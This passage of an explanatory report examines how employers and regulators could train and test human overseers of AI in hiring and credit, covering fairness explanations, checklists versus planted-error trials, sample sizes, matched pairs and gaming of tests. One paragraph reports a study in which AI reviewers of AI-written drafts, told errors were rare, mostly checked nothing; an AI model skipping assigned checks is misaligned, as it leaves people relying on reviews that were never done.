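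The timing of training may matter more than its length. In *Behaviorally designed training leads to more diverse hiring*, Arslan, Chang and colleagues randomly assigned managers at a global telecommunications and engineering company to receive either no video or a link to a seven-minute video just before they chose whom to interview. In the video, two senior executives urged managers to judge applicants on skills and to consider which backgrounds and perspectives their team lacked. The study covered 3,385 managers and 10,433 vacancies.

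The video raised the chance that a woman would be on the shortlist by 3.0 percentage points (confidence interval 0.8 to 5.3), but did not significantly increase the hiring of women. The chance of being hired rose by 2.1 points (0.3 to 4.0) for applicants from outside the country of the job, though the researchers had not planned to analyze nationality. These figures include managers who never watched the video.

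Unlike most of the laboratory studies, this experiment measured real decisions. A short reminder just before a decision would also be easy to try with overseers. But a more diverse shortlist does not prove that each decision was fairer, and the managers may have done what senior executives asked without learning anything about fairness.

### Showing the AI's bias on the screen

An employer could instead show overseers how an AI is biased as they make decisions. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested this with 48 Americans without special expertise, half Black and half white. Participants decided whether to grant parole to fictional candidates, whose criminal histories came from real records. The researchers used each history for both Black and white men and women, to remove the link between race and criminal history.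 They counted a decision as correct if it denied parole to someone whose record showed a later offence or granted it to someone whose record did not.

Each participant worked under three conditions, in varying order: alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart. The chart showed how strongly the AI was biased, against which racial group, and which features contributed to the bias. The researchers simulated both the charts and the recommendations, and the recommendations were right only half the time.

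They measured unfairness as the size of the gap in each person's accuracy between Black and white candidates, and between men and women, whichever group was judged more accurately. The last row of the table is a rough estimate of the gap that chance alone would produce.

| | Alone | With AI | With AI and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Correct decisions | 60% | 59% | 60% |
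| Accuracy gap by race, in points | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Accuracy gap by sex, in points | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap expected by chance, in points | 27 | 19 | 14 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer, but the gaps would have shrunk anyway because participants made more decisions in each successive column. Even if someone has no racial bias, getting one more candidate right in one group than in the other creates a gap of 25 points when there are four Black and four white candidates, but only 6 points when there are 16 in each group.

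The gaps the researchers found are close to or below what chance would produce in unbiased people, although they had concluded from a simulation beforehand that the unequal numbers of decisions would not matter. The gap between men and women also shrank about as much as the racial gap, even though the charts showed only racial bias. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the charts reduced discrimination, and repeating it with equal numbers of decisions would be a much better test.

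Participants also agreed with the AI almost as often with the chart (57%) as without it (59%), a difference that was not statistically significant. They rated the version with the chart lower for ease of use (65 out of 100) than working alone (76).

The lending experiment by Goyal and colleagues provides better evidence that explanations help, at least when people also know which features are proxies for sex. Such information can help an overseer with limited moral sensitivity notice the problem, but it does not give them more reason to care about it or more authority to act on it.

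### Whose moral view?

Employees may object that ethics training makes them adopt their employer's morality. The objection has merit because people disagree about what fairness requires. Daish and colleagues describe two common definitions of fairness, demographic parity, which requires similar outcomes for each group, and equality of opportunity, which requires similar selection rates for qualified people in each group.

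Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women who apply for a job are qualified. If an employer interviews half the qualified people in each group, it will interview 30 men and 20 women. This satisfies equality of opportunity but violates demographic parity, so a trainer who presents either definition as the only meaning of fairness is taking a position on a disputed question.

Moral exercises avoid this by not teaching any conclusions. Some participants found that unsettling and asked what made their recommendations morally correct. Crafa and Scantamburlo answer that moral decisions can rarely be sorted into right and wrong, but that people can recognise a good process for making them. This answer is reasonable where the law leaves a choice, but a group can listen carefully to everyone and still agree on something unlawful. It can also put pressure on minority views. One student would have made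 sustainability the priority, but the group settled on shared concerns such as data privacy.

In the hiring video, by contrast, executives told managers what the company wanted. A second version, about effective teams with no mention of diversity, had no significant effect compared with no video. Training may change behaviour more when the goal is explicit, but most of the differences between the two versions were too small to be sure.

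Employers can reduce the problem by teaching legal duties as fixed and leaving disputed questions open. A recruiter has to know that rejecting an applicant because of her sex is unlawful, whatever the recruiter believes. Where the law allows more than one measure of fairness, the deployer should choose one, explain why, and let overseers argue against it. The law also reflects moral choices, which vary between countries, but it binds employees whether or not they attend a course.

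Trainers can assess how people reason without requiring a particular answer. Two trainees might disagree about whether a five-year career break matters for a nursing job. Both could do well if they identified the relevant facts, considered who would be affected and answered the best argument against their own view.

Skill in giving reasons can also help people defend a prejudiced choice. Trainees should therefore test their own reasons, for example by rereading the nurse's file with a man's name on it and asking whether the career break still seems to matter as much.

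## How an overseer's competence could be tested

An employer that has trained its reviewers still has to find out whether they can do the job. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm, for instance, that the training took place and that the system has a stop button. A tester could instead give reviewers work containing known errors and count how many they catch. Langer, Lazar and Baum expect tests of compliance with the EU AI Act to fall somewhere between these two approaches.

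### What a checklist can establish

Checklists are cheap and clear. A small firm can see what it has to do before it buys a system, and an inspector can ask hundreds of firms the same questions. A checklist is also enough for some requirements. For example, no experiment is needed to show that there is a problem if nobody can stop the system, or if a reviewer needs a manager's signature for every override.

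But a firm can truthfully tick every box on a checklist for an overseer who misses most errors. One sample item in Langer, Lazar and Baum's paper is that the overseer has had adequate training to understand what the system can and cannot do. Uber could have ticked that item for Rafaela Vasquez, who had passed a written test and a driving test before the Tempe crash.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists compliance questions for recruitment systems that have the same weakness. One is whether overseers are "adequately trained to recognise these risks", which restates what an auditor needs to find out. Another is what level of AI literacy overseers need, which the employer has to answer.

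A longer list would not solve the problem. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that no list could be complete, because items could cover the overseer's skills, the length of shifts and much else, at any level of detail. It is also unclear how often the audit should be repeated. Where the standard is vague, almost any arrangement could pass, because a company can argue in hindsight that its own was the best possible.

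### What a trial can establish

In a trial, overseers monitor an AI system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the system correctly. This gives direct evidence of how well they oversee the system, unlike training records or users' impressions.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned the display that people use to check the work of AI agents. With the new display, participants found errors faster and reported more confidence, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. A firm that only surveyed its users would probably have concluded that oversight had improved.

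A trial can also show how many mistakes the AI causes, if the same people work with and without it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites such a study, in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

Trials are expensive and need people who know how to design and interpret experiments. Results from one workplace may not hold in another, and a software update or new staff can make them outdated. Langer, Lazar and Baum add that a single study seldom settles a question such as which kind of explanation helps most, so regulators may need to rely on analyses that combine many studies.

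They suggest combining the two methods, for instance by running a trial when a checklist does not give a clear enough result. That would save money, but a checklist result can be clear and still misleading, as Uber's training records might have been. It would be safer to choose the method according to the possible harm, and to require trials for the most dangerous uses even from firms that pass the checklist.

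A less demanding compromise is to attach a measurement to each item on the list. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI that writes and tests software, does this for human review. It measures competence by the share of planted faults that reviewers catch without the AI's help. An auditor checks whether reviewers have enough time by comparing how long reviews take with how long reviewers are allowed. The auditor checks vigilance by tracking the catch rate over time and comparing how often reviewers override the AI with how often it is wrong.

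Langer, Lazar and Baum published a revised version, *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*, in the proceedings of a November 2025 conference. Its abstract makes the same basic argument but puts more emphasis on when to update the tests.

### Walter's proposal for compulsory tests

In *Human Oversight Done Right* (2023), Walter, an economist at the German research institute ZEW, proposed that the draft AI Act require tests of human oversight for every high-risk use. These would check whether people can judge the quality of the AI's advice and overrule it when necessary. The simplest test would compare the outcomes under human oversight with the outcomes if nobody had intervened. Walter recommended that the law limit or prohibit human oversight where it failed to prevent harm, made harm worse or introduced new biases.

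Walter treats recognising bad advice and correcting it as separate skills. In an experiment by Biermann, Horton and Walter, a simple explanation of a biased algorithm helped more people identify the bias, but their decisions were no better on average. Feedback on past decisions improved both identification and decisions. A test in which reviewers only flag suspicious outputs would therefore not measure whether they can correct them.

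Removing a reviewer who fails the test could leave a biased system running alone. Walter addressed this problem in The Parliament Magazine, where he called for randomised controlled trials within the Act's conformity assessments, the checks a system must pass before it goes on the market. He wrote that if oversight cannot prevent a system's biases, nobody should use the system in its current form. For a system that is unsafe without supervision, that rule is better than removing the reviewer, which makes sense only if the AI does less harm alone.

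EU legislators did not adopt the proposal, and Article 14 does not require anyone to test overseers. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, most providers will assess their own systems, with outside checks only in very limited cases. A provider's assessment happens before the system reaches the market, so it cannot show how a particular bank's staff will perform under that bank's targets.

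Some regulators have moved closer to Walter's position, though they don't require a trial. Spain's AI agency suggests a "forced error" as one measure, and US federal agencies must assess the people who operate their high-impact AI. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document on reviewing automated decisions, has a section on testing and monitoring. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that the authority published final guidelines in July 2025.

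The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has advised companies to use monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* reports that in 2026 the ICO said it expects employers that automate recruitment decisions to test regularly for bias and review it monthly. These checks are useful, but they don't show how many errors a reviewer catches.

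*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* predicts that until the AI Act's duties for hiring and credit systems apply in December 2027, contracts will determine whether human oversight is real, if anything does. For example, a bank could refuse to pay for a credit system until its own staff have shown in a trial that they can correct it.

### A trial for credit or hiring reviewers

A lender or employer could run a trial as follows.

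1. Define the errors. The lender lists the mistakes a reviewer should catch and the right response to each. Examples are a debt that the system counts twice, a monthly income recorded as an annual one, and severance pay that the system ignores. In hiring, the AI might overlook a required licence in a CV.
2. Prepare the cases. Testers take old applications, change the identifying details and add errors like those the system has really made. Independent experts check that each case has only one defensible answer.
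3. Mix them into ordinary work. The planted cases appear in the reviewer's normal queue, and the software blocks any letter or payment that would otherwise follow.
4. Keep working conditions normal. Reviewers have their usual caseload, targets and interruptions. The trial runs for weeks, so that it includes Friday afternoons, when the Chinese loan officers made worse decisions.
5. Record the whole response. A reviewer who notices an error must also correct the result or send the case to someone who can.
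6. Check the other cases. Some real applications will contain real errors, and a reviewer who finds one should not have it counted as a false alarm. Experts therefore examine every objection to an unplanted case, as well as a random sample of the cases the reviewer accepted.
7. Score hits and false alarms. The lender compares both rates with standards it set before the trial. It can also calculate d′ and c, to separate skill from readiness to object.
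8. Repeat the trial after a significant change to the AI, the screen, the caseload or the staff. A few planted cases in between can reveal a gradual decline.

If the lender also wants to know whether a course works, it can randomly choose half of its reviewers to take the course first, then test everyone before the other half take it.

A reviewer can score low for different reasons. Gaube and colleagues list preconditions for effective oversight that testers could use to find the cause. Testers would check whether the reviewer had the necessary information, noticed it and interpreted it correctly, then whether the reviewer was able to act and had a workable way to intervene. A reviewer who misread a payslip may need training, but if the payslip never appeared on the screen, the lender needs to change what the screen shows.

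### How many errors a trial needs

If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, a reviewer has to see about 5,000 cases to encounter 50 errors. Planting errors makes the trial much shorter, as the table shows for a reviewer who handles 40 cases a day.

| Share of cases with an error | Cases needed for 50 errors | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, with no planting | 5,000 | 125 |
| 2% | 2,500 | 63 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 25 |
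| 20% | 250 | 6 |

A trial with a high error rate would be the shortest but also the least realistic, because people search more carefully when errors are common, as the airport research showed. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) found similar behaviour in AI reviewers that checked AI-written drafts for wrong figures. Reviewers that were told the true error rate checked more as it rose. At a rate of 2%, three in four checked nothing, though the reviewers missed no errors in what they did check. The experiment is not direct evidence about people. A rate of around 5% would be a reasonable compromise, provided the lender remembers that reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of errors in ordinary work.

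Suppose a reviewer catches 45 of 50 planted errors, or 90%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of long-run catch rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 79% to 96%. The lower end is below 80%, so the trial does not establish that the reviewer meets an 80% standard. If the reviewer caught 90 of 100, the interval would be about 83% to 94%, and the reviewer would pass.

Oversight may not help even when the reviewer catches most of the AI's errors. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of the errors but also overturns 10% of the AI's correct recommendations. If the AI makes 10 errors in 1,000 ordinary cases, the reviewer corrects nine of them but overturns 99 of the 990 correct recommendations, leaving 100 wrong decisions instead of 10. This oversight fails Walter's simplest test unless a missed error does more than 11 times as much harm as a wrong override.

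This calculation has to use the natural error rate. Planted errors give the reviewer more chances to correct a mistake than the real job does, so just counting wrong decisions during the trial would make oversight look better than it is. The lender could also reduce the damage by sending objections to a second reviewer instead of reversing the decision at once.

### When people disagree about the right answer

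A tester who makes the system count a debt twice knows that the output is wrong. Unfair outputs are harder to plant. Langer, Baum and Schlicker explain that signal detection theory applies to unfairness only after someone has chosen a standard of fairness, because without one nobody can tell which of the overseer's objections are hits and which are false alarms.

Suppose an AI scores 100 job applicants and gives 20 of them low scores because they took a career break. A reviewer objects to 16 of those 20 scores and to four of the other 80. If the employer's standard is that career breaks should not count, the reviewer has caught 80% of the unfair scores and raised false alarms on 5% of the rest. If the standard allows the AI to deduct points for lost experience, and the scores contain no other errors, the same 20 objections are all false alarms.

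The employer therefore has to choose its standard before the trial. The result will show how well reviewers apply that standard, but not whether it is just. Several methods can make the test less dependent on a disputed choice.

Test cases based on clear legal violations are the easiest to defend. A reviewer who accepts a system's rejection of an applicant because she is pregnant has made a mistake, whatever their own view of fairness. These cases test knowledge of the law and willingness to apply it. But unlawful reasons rarely appear explicitly in a real system's output, so a reviewer could pass easily and still miss discrimination that works through a proxy.

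Matched pairs are closer to the real problem. The tester makes two copies of an application that differ only in a protected trait, such as sex, and gives both the same low AI score. The reviewer sees the copies weeks apart, mixed in with other cases. The reviewer should normally make the same decision on both, so the tester doesn't need to know which decision is correct.

Suppose a reviewer sees 100 pairs and treats both copies alike in 84. They override the low score only for the man in 12 pairs and only for the woman in four. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so even 100 pairs may not settle whether the reviewer is biased. Matched pairs also fail to detect a rule that treats the copies alike but burdens one group more. For example, a reviewer who marks down every career break would treat both copies the same, even though more women than men may have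 taken one.

The tester can use the same pairs to test whether reviewers notice bias in the AI. The AI gives the two copies different scores, and the reviewer sees them side by side. A reviewer who objects is clearly right, although in ordinary work reviewers would not have the second copy to compare.

An expert panel can judge cases that the law and matched pairs don't settle. Suppose five experts independently assess 200 outputs, and at least four of them agree on 140. The tester can score reviewers on those 140, but this leaves out the 60 cases that most need good judgement. For those 60, it would be fairer to check whether a reviewer disagrees with the experts more often than the experts disagree with one another. The experts may also all miss the same problem, so the panel should include people with experience of the groups the system could harm.

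Assessors can also score the reviewer's reasons. Air traffic control offers a model for doing this consistently. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes an assessment, based on a basic course for controllers, that the researchers used to test AI agents. An instructor observes three 30-minute simulations, rates each competency on a four-point scale and writes down the evidence for the rating. A certified assessor then examines every rating below the top one. A candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass.

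Assessors could rate a hiring reviewer in the same way, on whether the reviewer found the relevant facts, considered who would be affected and applied the employer's standard. Two assessors should score some of the same answers separately, to show how much the scores depend on the assessor.

Scoring overseers on the reasons they give favours people who explain themselves well. The Dutch Data Protection Authority gives the example of an interviewer who thinks a candidate lacks leadership qualities, but starts to doubt this because an algorithm has given the candidate's cover letter a 9. The interviewer may be right but find a judgement based on experience harder to explain than a number. Assessors should therefore not treat a short or hesitant explanation as proof of poor judgement.

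People who monitor fairness across many decisions need a different test, and there is little existing material to reuse. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), a study in which 70 people investigated bias with a fairness assessment tool, found no validated test of how people understand fairness measures, so it used one written for the study. About 72% of the points concerned the tool's own weighted fairness score, so another employer would need to change the test considerably before using it. The study's practical tasks, in which participants had to identify the group that suffered the most bias and investigate possible causes, would transfer more easily.

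Legal violations and matched pairs are the most defensible basis for a pass mark. Panels and scored reasons suit training better, where an assessor can discuss a disputed answer instead of failing someone for it. None of these tests fully shows whether a reviewer will object when a manager wants the case closed, but unannounced cases in ordinary work come closer than an exam.

### Testing one person or the whole arrangement

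Certifying a reviewer requires testing that person individually, but reviewers can catch only the errors that reach them. Suppose a lender's system makes 100 errors and sends staff only the applications it scores with low confidence, which include 30 of the errors. Reviewers who catch 90% of the errors they see will catch 27. Each reviewer may deserve a certificate, even though the lender misses the other 73 errors.

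Even overseers with good judgement can fail if they lack authority. In 2020 the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

An employer could test the whole arrangement by planting a pattern instead of a single error. In a copy of the hiring system with invented applicants, testers could slightly lower one group's scores for a month. They would record how long the technician took to notice, whether the report reached the compliance officer and when somebody stopped the system. The test could also show whether two overseers were each leaving the problem to the other, which can't be found by testing one person alone.

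The employer should also compare the final decisions with those made by people alone and by the AI alone. Kaya and Bogers did this for gender balance at the Danish job portal, and note that such comparisons are still rare in research on hiring.

### Gaming and the treatment of workers

Reviewers who suspect a test can protect themselves by objecting to almost everything, so their score has to include the false-alarm rate. They may also learn to recognise the planted cases or warn their colleagues about them. Testers can make this harder by using many different errors and replacing them often, as airports do with their image libraries.

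Employers could also cheat by planting obvious mistakes, testing only their best staff, reducing the caseload during the trial or choosing the pass mark after seeing the results. An outside body should therefore approve the plan in advance and select at least some of the cases. The override rate is even easier to manipulate, because reviewers can raise it by rejecting a few good recommendations.

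Secret tests can also be unfair to the people who take them. An employer should tell reviewers that planted cases exist and how it will use the results, without saying when the cases will appear. Reviewers should be able to see the cases they got wrong and dispute the official answer, particularly where fairness is at issue.

Small samples can also make scores unfair. Suppose 100 reviewers would each catch 90% of errors in the long run. If each is tested on only ten planted errors, about seven reviewers will score below 80% by chance. A score based on so few cases may justify another test or extra practice, but not dismissal.

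The employer must also ask whether anyone could have found the error in the time allowed. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* quotes the Dutch authority as saying that responsibility for human intervention "should not lie with the assessor alone". If most of a team misses the same error, the employer should examine the workload, the screen and the training before blaming anyone.

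### The cost for small firms

A large lender can run a trial without taking its reviewers away from their work for long. In a trial of 1,000 cases with 5% planted errors, 950 are applications that staff would have reviewed anyway, and the 50 planted cases take one reviewer a little over a day. Preparing the planted cases and having experts check the objections will probably cost more than the reviewer's time.

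A firm that reviewed only 300 applications a year and planted errors at the same rate would need more than three years to show its only recruiter 50 of them, and by then the AI would probably have changed. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that small businesses without a compliance department may hesitate to use AI at all if they cannot tell what the law requires.

Small firms could share most of the cost. A trade association or regulator could maintain a bank of test cases and run larger trials with reviewers from many firms to find out which training and working conditions produce good results. Each firm would then use the checklist to confirm it had adopted those conditions, and give its own reviewer a short, concentrated session of test cases. Twenty cases in an afternoon are too few to establish a precise catch rate, but they can reveal a reviewer who does not understand the system at all.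 The AI's provider could also supply cases. Somebody else should choose which ones to use, because the provider has an interest in making its product look easy to oversee.
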